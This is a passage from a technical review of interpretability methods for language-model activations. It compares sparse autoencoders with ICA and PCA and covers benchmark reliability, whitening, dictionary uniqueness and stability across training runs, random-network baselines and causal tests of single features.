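Human labels do not show whether a direction is useful for picking out a concept. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced tests to measure this. The researchers point out that accurate reconstruction is not enough, because an SAE with unlimited features could memorise every activation vector and reconstruct it perfectly with one active feature. In their comparison of more than 200 SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than some other types at the same sparsity, but separated concepts better.

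One of the tests, sparse probing, measures how well a few features can detect a concept, such as "news about world affairs". It selects the k features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, trains a simple classifier on them, and measures the classifier's accuracy on new texts.

Liu and Han ran this test with ICA, PCA and public SAEs on two layers of each model. They counted the positive and negative sides of each ICA or PCA component as separate features, because the two sides often respond to different things. ICA was competitive with the SAEs and consistently better than PCA. Its advantage over PCA is that it concentrates the information about a concept in fewer coordinates. A linear classifier that could use every signed coordinate would do equally well with the full set of either PCA or ICA components, since each set is a linear transformation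 of the other.

Targeted probe perturbation tests whether we can remove one concept without affecting others. It trains a classifier for each of several concepts, sets to zero the N features most closely tied to one of them, and compares the damage to that concept's classifier with the damage to the rest. In all three models, ICA did better than the SAEs when N was small or moderate, but the SAEs caught up or overtook it when N was large. Liu and Han explain on the *ICA Lens* website that removing 500 features causes broad disruption because it removes much of ICA's small set. ICA finds at most 768 components in GPT-2 Small, while a public SAE has many thousands of features.

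The perturbation result is weak evidence because the test is unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. With 50 features removed, the average perturbation score was 0.094, and two scores had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 removed, the scores were steadier, but they fell as an SAE trained, as if training made it worse. Chanin advises against using this test to evaluate SAEs. Liu and Han cite the warning and do not rely on the test alone.

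Sparse probing was more reliable. When the probe uses one feature, a difference of 0.035 in accuracy is reliable, and with five features 0.012 is enough. An extended version with 113 datasets was the most reliable test that Chanin examined. Even so, the tests are better at separating very different methods than similar ones. They ranked four SAEs from two very different designs in broadly similar ways (average rank correlation 0.44), but their rankings of four variants of one design were almost unrelated (0.08). PCA and ICA differ a great deal, so this problem should affect the comparison between them less.

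### How far ICA and SAEs agree

If a layer had independent sparse features and no more of them than dimensions, a well-trained SAE and a successful run of ICA should return the same directions. Liu and Han looked for the closest public SAE feature to each ICA component, measured by the absolute cosine similarity between their directions. They list the lowest, median and highest values among the components that the annotators had examined:

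| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The closest of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.15 to a given direction, so the median match is much better than chance but far from exact. In all three low-similarity examples, the matching SAE feature was inactive on the text that most strongly activated the ICA component, while in the other six it was active.

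The partial agreement means that the assumptions behind the theory fail for these layers, that at least one of the methods has not found the features, or both. We cannot tell from the comparison which method is closer to the truth. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds also partly disagree. A large mismatch between ICA and SAEs is partly unavoidable because ICA returns at most d directions. If a layer of GPT-2 Small represents several thousand features, ICA cannot find them all, and some of its components may be mixtures of features.

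ICA components and SAE features also differ in how their activations vary along a text. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, one financial ICA component in GPT-2 Small stays active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". The SAE features mostly peak on a single token or a short span. This difference comes partly from the methods themselves, since SAE training penalises activity and ICA has no threshold below which a component switches off.

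### Whitening activations before training an SAE

ICA routinely whitens its data, but SAE training usually omits this step. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) tested whether whitening would help. They first simulated two sparse features in two dimensions and tried about a million pairs of dictionary directions. Without whitening, the pair that gave the sparsest codes could differ from the true pair, but after whitening, the sparsest codes came from pairs close to the true one.

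This is sometimes possible without whitening. Suppose all dictionary columns have length one and only one feature is active, producing an activation vector of length t. By the triangle inequality, the code for this vector has an L1 norm of at least t, and the norm equals t if the dictionary contains the feature's direction. The L1 penalty therefore favours the true dictionary in the running example, where two features are rarely active together. Whitening matters more when features are often active together.

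Sarawatula and Klindt then trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without whitening. Some used the usual ReLU and L1 penalty, and others were Top-K SAEs, which keep only the K largest hidden activations on each input. The SAEs trained with whitening computed their codes from whitened activations, but the researchers undid the whitening before measuring the reconstruction error. They evaluated the SAEs with sparse probing, targeted perturbation and a test called spurious correlation removal. This last test starts with a classifier that confuses two attributes, such as profession and gender, and measures how much removing the features tied to the unwanted attribute improves the classifier.

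| Test | ReLU SAE | ReLU SAE, whitened | Top-K SAE | Top-K SAE, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

The gain in sparse probing is about 0.055 for both types of SAE, which is above the 0.035 threshold for a single comparison in Chanin's audit. The perturbation score of the ReLU SAEs rose by 372%, but from a value close to zero. Chanin considers both the perturbation test and the spurious correlation removal test unfit for purpose. Neither score changed significantly for the Top-K SAEs.

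These results make whitening worth trying, but ICA theory does not fully explain them. Whitening makes the feature directions perpendicular only when there are no more features than dimensions, but these SAEs had 16,384 or 65,536 features for at most 2,304 dimensions. Whitening also scales up activations along directions with little variance, some of which may contain mostly noise. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that this is why the whitened SAEs explain less of the variance.

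*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that the effect of whitening on reconstruction depends on the model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where nearly all the variance lies along the first principal component, whitening reduced the reconstruction error in the remaining directions by 39%. But the total error became 2.4 times as large, because the whitened SAE reconstructed the first component less accurately. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, whitening reduced the error outside the first component by less than 2%, and in Gemma-2-2B that error rose slightly.

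### What PCA is still good for

PCA prepares data for ICA and is also a useful baseline for judging reconstruction. *Massive Activations* compared PCA with Top-K SAEs that had four times as many features as dimensions and 64 active features per token. The table shows the share of variance each method left unexplained, excluding the first principal component.

| Model | PCA, same 64 components for every token | PCA, best 64 components for each token | SAE, 64 features |
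|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 44% | 21% |

An SAE can do better than PCA's fixed set of directions because it can use different directions for each token. Selecting PCA directions separately for each token closes less than half of the gap between them in GPT-2. The rest of the SAE's advantage comes from its dictionary, which is larger and fitted to sparse combinations. PCA is therefore a good choice for compressing activations into one small set of coordinates, but not for describing each token with a few directions.

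PCA is also good at finding a single direction with far more variance than any other. In the middle layers of the ten language models in the study, the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance, mostly because of a few tokens with enormous activations. In GPT-2, leaving out the first token of each text reduced the first component's share from 97% to 4%.

Such a direction can make an SAE look much better than it is. Let w₁ be the first component's share of the variance, U₁ the unexplained fraction of the variance along it, and U_rest the unexplained fraction of everything else. The total unexplained fraction is

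U = w₁U₁ + (1 − w₁)U_rest.

An SAE reconstructs the first component almost perfectly, so U₁ is close to zero and U_rest ≈ U/(1 − w₁). For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 99.888% and U is 0.037%, so U_rest ≈ 0.00037/0.00112, or 33%. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but fails to explain about a third of the variance outside the first component.

The study's remedy is to subtract the first principal component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE then left 22% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, down from 33%. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction also damaged the model's predictions 44% less. The study reports the same comparison for eight other models, in which the reconstruction error outside the first component fell by 0.8% to 4.9%.

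## Do sparse autoencoders recover a unique dictionary?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can recover a unique dictionary from suitable synthetic data. But on language-model activations, two SAEs that differ only in their random initial weights usually share only some of their features. Recovery can fail for three reasons. The data may not determine a unique dictionary. If they do, a different dictionary may optimize the training objective. Even if the objective has the right optimum, training may end at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

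*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it converges to the same features as one trained on all of it if three conditions hold: sampling error vanishes, training approaches the lowest possible loss, and every solution with that loss has the same features. More data guarantees only the first condition.

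### Agreement between runs is not recovery

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so researchers compare the dictionaries learned in different training runs. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) match the columns of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize their average absolute cosine similarity, and use that average to measure agreement between runs. With synthetic data, where the true dictionary is known, they can compute the same score against it.

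If two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but two runs can also agree and both be wrong. When the variances differ, PCA returns the same directions every time, and in the running example those directions are wrong. SAEs can also make the same mistake on every run. When a child feature occurs only with its parent, the sparsest dictionary contains a direction that merges the two, so even perfectly trained SAEs would all learn it.

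Song and colleagues tested recovery with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active on each of 50,000 samples. A Top-K SAE with K = 3 scored 0.97 against the true dictionary, while a standard ReLU SAE scored 0.63. For each SAE, agreement between runs was close to its score against the true dictionary. But two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the standard SAE had learned little. The experiment therefore shows that agreement between runs matches recovery of the true dictionary when both are near perfect or near chance, which is weak evidence that they match in between.

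Song and colleagues explain the Top-K result with a uniqueness theorem related to Hillar and Sommer's. The theorem requires perfect reconstruction and, for this small problem, relies on 940,800 suitably chosen samples. That is about 19 times as many as the experiment used, so the theorem's conditions are far from necessary. SAEs trained on language models cannot meet these conditions, because they do not reconstruct real activations perfectly.

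### A training method with a guarantee

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove a result that also covers training. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few features with non-negative coefficients, and that there may be more features than dimensions. For example, a model about to predict the word "burglary" might combine a feature for a muddy footprint with one for a broken window. The coefficients are non-negative because the opposite of a feature's direction would often represent a different or contradictory concept.

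Their algorithm uses no sparsity penalty. Each hidden unit applies an activation function to wᵀx + b, and the algorithm adjusts the bias b, which sets the unit's threshold, during training so that the unit is active rarely, but not never. A high threshold helps because it favors inputs that contain the feature. In the earlier example of 4,096 features, each active on 1% of inputs, in 768 dimensions, interference along one feature's direction has a standard deviation of 2.3. With a threshold at three times that value, a unit is active on about 0.4% of inputs, and the feature is present on about 65% of these. The threshold uses the tails of the distribution, which the covariance does not describe.

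Chen and colleagues define when the features in this model are identifiable and prove that, under further conditions, bias adaptation recovers all of them. The proof relies on a wide network to provide a good starting point. A practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, assigns each group of units a different target activation frequency. They report that, on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and learned more consistent features than the methods they compared it with. The proof applies to a real network only if the network's activations follow the assumed model.

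### Correct directions, wrong values

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They analyse an SAE without biases or a sparsity penalty, which computes c = ReLU(Mx) and x̂ = Mᵀc. The features are independent and non-negative. Cui and colleagues argue that the true directions, M = Aᵀ, minimise the reconstruction error if the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. Even with these directions, the SAE can return the wrong feature values. They give two examples with three features in a plane:

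| Directions | True values | SAE's values | Squared error in x | Squared error in the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perpendicular to an opposite pair | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Three at 120 degrees | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

If r contains the errors in the feature values, the squared error in x minus the squared error in the values is

rᵀ(AᵀA − I)r.

This difference is negative in both examples because overlapping features point away from each other, so their errors cancel in x.

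The two failures have different causes. In the first example, the true values and the SAE's values produce the same activation vector, so no method could tell them apart without other information. In the second, the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reproduce x exactly with only two active features. The SAE misses this solution because it computes each feature's value from a single dot product.

Neither failure occurs if only one feature is active at a time. Cui and colleagues therefore conclude that SAEs fully recover extremely sparse features. They also state that the optimal dictionary is unique in this case if the SAE has as many hidden units as there are features.

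But uniqueness also requires a limit or penalty on the number of active units. Suppose four features point along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Four ReLU units with these directions reconstruct every vector in the plane exactly, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. The reconstruction stays exact if we rotate all four units by any angle, so the loss cannot identify the directions, which is the same rotation problem as in PCA. Four such units also reconstruct the second example exactly, while the true dictionary leaves an error of 0.03. The claim that the true directions are optimal therefore fails for polygons when the SAE has at least twice as many units as dimensions.

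As a remedy, Cui and colleagues give less weight to the reconstruction error of entries of x that mix more features. They report that this makes SAE features more interpretable. This reweighting cannot help in cases like the first example, where x does not contain the missing information.

These analyses assume that true sparse features generated the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) drops that assumption and studies the constraints that any optimal dictionary must satisfy.

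### How much do two runs share?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two Top-K SAEs with 32,768 units on a layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the initial weights differed. They matched features between the SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Two runs of an SAE with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features.

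Some unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its match in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to local optima. The overlap rose with longer training but fell with more hidden units or more active units.

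Song and colleagues report a more optimistic-sounding result, an average similarity of about 0.80 between Top-K SAEs trained on language-model activations. The two results are compatible. If half the features matched perfectly and half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 units each on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the initial weights. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each unit.

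| SAE | Active units per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-K | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-K | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The standard ReLU SAE was the most stable here, as it was for Paulo and Belrose, but it performed far worse than Top-K when Song and colleagues tested both against a known dictionary. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but stability alone is not a good enough reason to choose an SAE.

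The unstable features matter less to reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many of them to compensate. Reconstruction still worsened much less than when they switched off stable features. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to spelling. Machine-written explanations mentioned substrings for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of stable features.

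The individual unstable directions changed from run to run, but a subspace fitted to one SAE's unstable directions also fitted those of the other SAEs well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly, but the directions they learned for these 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The classical uniqueness theorems do not cover these 20 features, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

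Stability seems to reflect something the network has learned. When SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although machine-written explanations of the features could still score well. Stability also need not reduce accuracy much. New SAEs that started from the most reproducible features pooled across several runs, and were then trained briefly, explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones.

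### Does more data help?

Training SAEs on more data makes their features more reproducible, but probably not completely so. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows the percentage of features shared with the reference, by the same criterion that Paulo and Belrose used. (BatchTopK limits the number of active units over a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token.)

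| Model | SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

The SAEs needed much less data to reconstruct activations well than to learn stable features. On Gemma, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored within 0.007 of the reference, on average, on a measure of how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's predictions, where 1 is perfect. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features have stabilized.

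The study does not compare two SAEs that were both trained on 500 million tokens, so we don't know how high the percentages could go. They may also overstate how often SAEs find the same features independently. In two of the three feature pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same initial weights.

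### Conditions for a nearly unique SAE

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which two SAEs must agree. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data produce almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. This definition requires the runs to agree with each other but does not require them to recover the true features.

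Nelson and colleagues first prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For example, an SAE might have the four dictionary directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, and allow two active units per input. The vector (3, 3) equals 3 times the first direction plus 3 times the second, but also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore reconstruct the vector perfectly without having any active units in common. For any number of active units K ≥ 2, the paper constructs a dictionary for which every continuous encoder has an alternative that satisfies the same error bound but activates different units on some inputs. This dictionary is an extreme case because all its columns lie in a K-dimensional subspace, and the theorem does not show that trained SAEs have this problem.

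The restricted isometry property would rule out such dictionaries. We cannot check it directly, because there are far too many possible sets of active units. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that the SAE uses. Let S be the set of units that are active on at least one of two inputs. The dictionary D satisfies their approximate restricted isometry property at level δ if ‖Dz‖² differs from ‖z‖² by at most a fraction δ for every such S and every code z that is zero outside S. To measure how far a dictionary is from this ideal, they use a quantity that, for columns of length one, equals

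R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (dᵢᵀdⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different columns in S. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, R is about 79/768, or 0.103. For a Top-K SAE trained on Pythia-160M it was 0.183, so units that are active together overlap more than random directions would.

Two further conditions concern the codes:

- **Rich active sets.** For every unit, there are two inputs on which it is the only active unit in common. For every pair of units, there are two inputs with no active units in common, one containing the first unit and the other the second.
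- **Diverse values.** When a given set of units is active, their values fill a region of positive volume instead of lying on a thin surface.

A child unit that is active only with its parent violates the first condition, because any two inputs that contain the child also contain the parent. A dictionary that replaces the child's direction with a merged one can satisfy the condition. The theorem's conditions can therefore favour agreement on the wrong dictionary, as absorption does.

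Under these conditions, two SAEs with a small enough reconstruction error have nearly the same dictionaries and codes. The proof resembles the classical argument about intersecting planes. Each active set spans a K-dimensional subspace, and because both SAEs reconstruct the same data well, a subspace of the first must lie close to one of the second. Two subspaces that share only one unit intersect in that unit's direction, which lets us match the units one by one. If no reconstruction error is longer than ε, matched columns differ by at most

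2(1 + 2/α) · 2√K ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

The constant ζ measures how diverse the values are. Both this bound and a similar one for the codes shrink to zero with ε.

The theorem requires a very small error ε. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, δ is about 0.75. With K = 40 and activation vectors of length one, ζ can be at most about 2, so ε must be below about 0.002. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M has a typical error of 0.38, and their most successful SAE on synthetic data has an error of about 0.03. Both errors are too large, so the theorem does not predict how stable these SAEs will be, although it identifies conditions that should help.

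After the conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, with the help of GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original diversity condition was too weak and replaced it with the one above. They verified the main argument and its error bounds in Lean, but derived one of the argument's assumptions from the new diversity condition in an ordinary written proof.

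### Three changes to the SAE

Based on the theory, Nelson and colleagues allowed codes to be negative by keeping the K largest activations in absolute value, added R to the training loss as a penalty, and replaced the single-step encoder with a five-step one.

The third change addresses the failure in Cui and colleagues' second example. A standard encoder computes all the dot products at once, so interference between features can hide one of them. Each step of the new encoder computes

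z ← threshold(Bz + W(x − b)),

where B is a learned matrix that can correct for interference from units that are already active. In the example with three directions at 120 degrees, we can use ReLU as the threshold, set W = Dᵀ, B = I − DᵀD and b = 0, and start from zero. The first step gives (0.3, 0, 0), as before. The second gives (0.3, 0.15, 0) and the fifth (0.39, 0.19, 0), close to the exact solution (0.4, 0.2, 0).

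Nelson and colleagues tested the changes on synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and on activations from Pythia-160M with the same dimensions and dictionary size. In the table, dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine similarity between matched columns from two runs. Code overlap is the number of units active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

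| SAE | Dictionary similarity, synthetic | Code overlap, synthetic | Squared error, synthetic | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Code overlap, Pythia | Squared error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.447 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With signed codes | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.318 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With signed codes and penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.318 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
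| With all three changes | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, allowing signed codes affected the dictionary most, probably because the Top-K SAE had too few units. The 4,096 features take both signs, so an SAE with non-negative codes would need 8,192 units, two per feature. If each run learned a random half of these, the dictionary similarity would be about 0.67 and the squared error about 0.5, not far from the measured 0.606 and 0.447. This explanation may be incomplete, because Song and colleagues' Top-K SAE recovered features of both signs with only one unit per feature.

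The encoder still limited how consistent the codes were. Nelson and colleagues took the dictionaries learned with signed codes and recomputed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm that adds one column at a time and refits the values. The code overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914, so the dictionaries could already support much more consistent codes. With the five-step encoder, the SAE achieved this consistency without a separate solver.

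On Pythia, signed codes raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.631, so two runs agreed on about 31 of the 40 active units per token instead of 23. The five-step encoder reconstructed the activations best, but its overlap (0.375) and dictionary similarity (0.797) were lower than those of the ordinary Top-K SAE. It also had the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest stability on activations from DINOv2, a vision model.

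### Why did the synthetic solution fail on real data?

Nelson and colleagues suspect that the problem is optimisation. The more expressive encoder can represent better solutions, but its training loss may also have more local optima. They add that the SAEs may have too few units for real activations.

Another possibility is that no single sparse dictionary fits the activations much better than all others. On synthetic data, the runs agreed more as error fell, as we would expect if they were approaching the same true dictionary. But on both real models, the two SAEs with the lowest errors had the least similar dictionaries. If real activations contain dense variation, dependent features or many features in a shared subspace, different dictionaries may reconstruct them about equally well, and a more flexible encoder can find more of these dictionaries. Runs with the standard encoder may then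 agree more because the encoder is restrictive, not because they are closer to the truth. This would fit the Pythia results, where codes computed from the signed dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit overlapped by only 0.398, compared with 0.631 for codes from the SAEs' own encoders.

Stability also fell in a less idealised simulation, where Nelson and colleagues drew the true directions from clusters instead of spreading them evenly. The SAE with all three changes reached a dictionary similarity of 0.932 and a code overlap of 0.873. The data were still exact sparse sums with independently drawn values, so overlap between the directions was enough to cause some disagreement.

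If runs disagree because training gets stuck in local optima, better training should reduce both the loss and the disagreement. If they disagree because many dictionaries fit equally well, they should continue to disagree even when they all reach the lowest possible loss. Standard benchmarks are unlikely to settle which explanation is right. On Pythia, all four SAEs detected concepts with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909, despite their different dictionaries.

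## Are the recovered directions the features the network uses?

Some recovered directions are features the network uses, but we cannot tell which ones from the activations alone. An identifiability theorem is about the sources s that generate x = A s. Which variables the network computes with also depends on what later layers do with x.

In the running example, with a₁ = (2, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1), ICA correctly returns the sources s₁ and s₂. Suppose the next layer has two neurons, with weights (1, −1) and (0, 1). Their inputs are 2s₁ and s₂, so the network uses each source separately. Now suppose the next layer instead has a single neuron with weights (1, 0). Its input is 2s₁ + s₂, so this network uses only a mixture of the sources. The distribution of x is the same in both cases, so a method that uses only these activations must give the same answer for both networks.

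### Sparse structure survives random weights

Language is sparse to begin with, because most words and topics are absent from any given passage. A network can pass this sparsity on without having learned to use it. If a layer multiplies x = A s by a weight matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WA)s,

which has the same sources and a new dictionary, WA. This is equally true if the weights are random. A method that works perfectly may therefore recover features of the text from an untrained network.

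Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained Top-K SAEs, with 32 active units per token, on five variants of each model:

| Variant | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Initial values, before training | Initial values, before training |
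| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Gaussian noise |
| Control | New noise each time a token occurs | Trained |

The Gaussian noise had the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix it replaced. In the control, a token has no consistent embedding, so the SAE's features should be impossible to explain.

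For 100 units from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation and then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the unit. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Training SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results in the two models where Heap and colleagues tried it.

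The features themselves did differ between the trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each unit's activation over different tokens, which is zero for a unit that responds to only one token. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features there depend more on meaning. In the random networks it stayed low. For example, one unit in the step-0 network responded to the word "trainers" whether it meant sports coaches, training equipment or shoes. Such a unit gets a high score because it is easy to explain.

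Random layers may also create sparse structure. A ReLU turns a Gaussian variable into one with an excess kurtosis of 2.4. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian data through a small random network with a ReLU, SAEs could encode the output almost as sparsely as when the input was made of sparse features. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparsity or create it. The control's poor scores suggest that the features are interpretable because the token embeddings are consistent.

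Heap and colleagues conclude that high average interpretability scores do not show that an SAE has found learned computations. They do not claim that SAEs fail to find such computations in trained networks, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline.

### The reply from SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their own benchmark, on layer 10 of Pythia-1B. They report that SAEs scored significantly higher on the trained network than on the randomly initialized (step-0) network by most metrics. The advantage was especially clear in sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. On the random network, SAE features detected concepts about as well as the raw activations, or worse.

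The reply weakens Heap and colleagues' result less than it might seem to. The interpretability score, which was their main concern, was only slightly higher for the trained network. Targeted probe perturbation favoured the random network, though Karvonen and colleagues warn that comparing this score across networks may be misleading. Chanin advises against both that test and spurious correlation removal, so most of the reply's evidence comes from sparse probing. A classifier given the whole activation vector reached 94% accuracy on the trained network and 84% on the random one, so some of the trained network's advantage in sparse probing comes from the networks and not the SAEs.

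Reproducibility seems to separate trained networks from random ones better, since Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable features in a GPT-2 with random weights.

### Random directions in the SAE

Another control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. They tested these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and summarise the results as follows:

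| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The milder constraint still lets the directions turn considerably. Among 73,728 directions drawn uniformly in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to a given feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it. Turning that direction toward the feature as far as the constraint allows raises the similarity to about 0.67. So an SAE trained under this constraint can learn something about a feature but can't recover its direction accurately. If it scores as well as an unconstrained SAE on a test, that test does not measure accurate recovery.

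The causal editing result is the most surprising because this test changes the network's behaviour. It copies SAE feature values from the "Tokyo" token to the "Paris" token and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. But the test first learns which features to copy, and may select many. A combination of inaccurate directions can probably produce the right edit, so success does not show that the network uses each direction as a feature.

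### Testing one feature at a time

Features that respond to a single token are the easiest to test individually, because we know what removing one should do. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) set such features to zero and measured the change in the token's logit, the score from which the model calculates the token's probability. Removing the features lowered the logit by a statistically significant amount in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer they tested.

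The effect depended on the SAE as well as the network. With SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, the token's rank among the model's predictions recovered to within twice its original value in 96% to 98% of cases, which suggests that other features carried the same information. With two other families of SAE, the drop in rank persisted. Cho and colleagues warn against assuming that a feature's causal role carries over from one SAE family to another.

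In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) audited SAEs in a toy network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into eight dimensions, x = A s, and reconstructs them as ReLU(Aᵀx + b). It represents 22 features well and drops the ten least important. Bal trained two Top-K SAEs with 128 units on x, one with K = 4 and a deliberately poor one with K = 13. A feature counts as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity to some dictionary column is at least 0.90.

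For each recovered feature, Bal checked whether the matching unit activates when only that feature is present. Bal then switched the unit off (ablation) or forced it on (steering), and divided the change in the feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. This ratio, called specificity, is high when the intervention changes the target output much more than the others.

| Result | K = 4 | K = 13 |
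|---|---|---|
| Features recovered, out of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but the unit never activates | 2 | 3 |
| Median specificity of ablation | 134 | 68 |
| Median specificity of steering | 38 | 17 |

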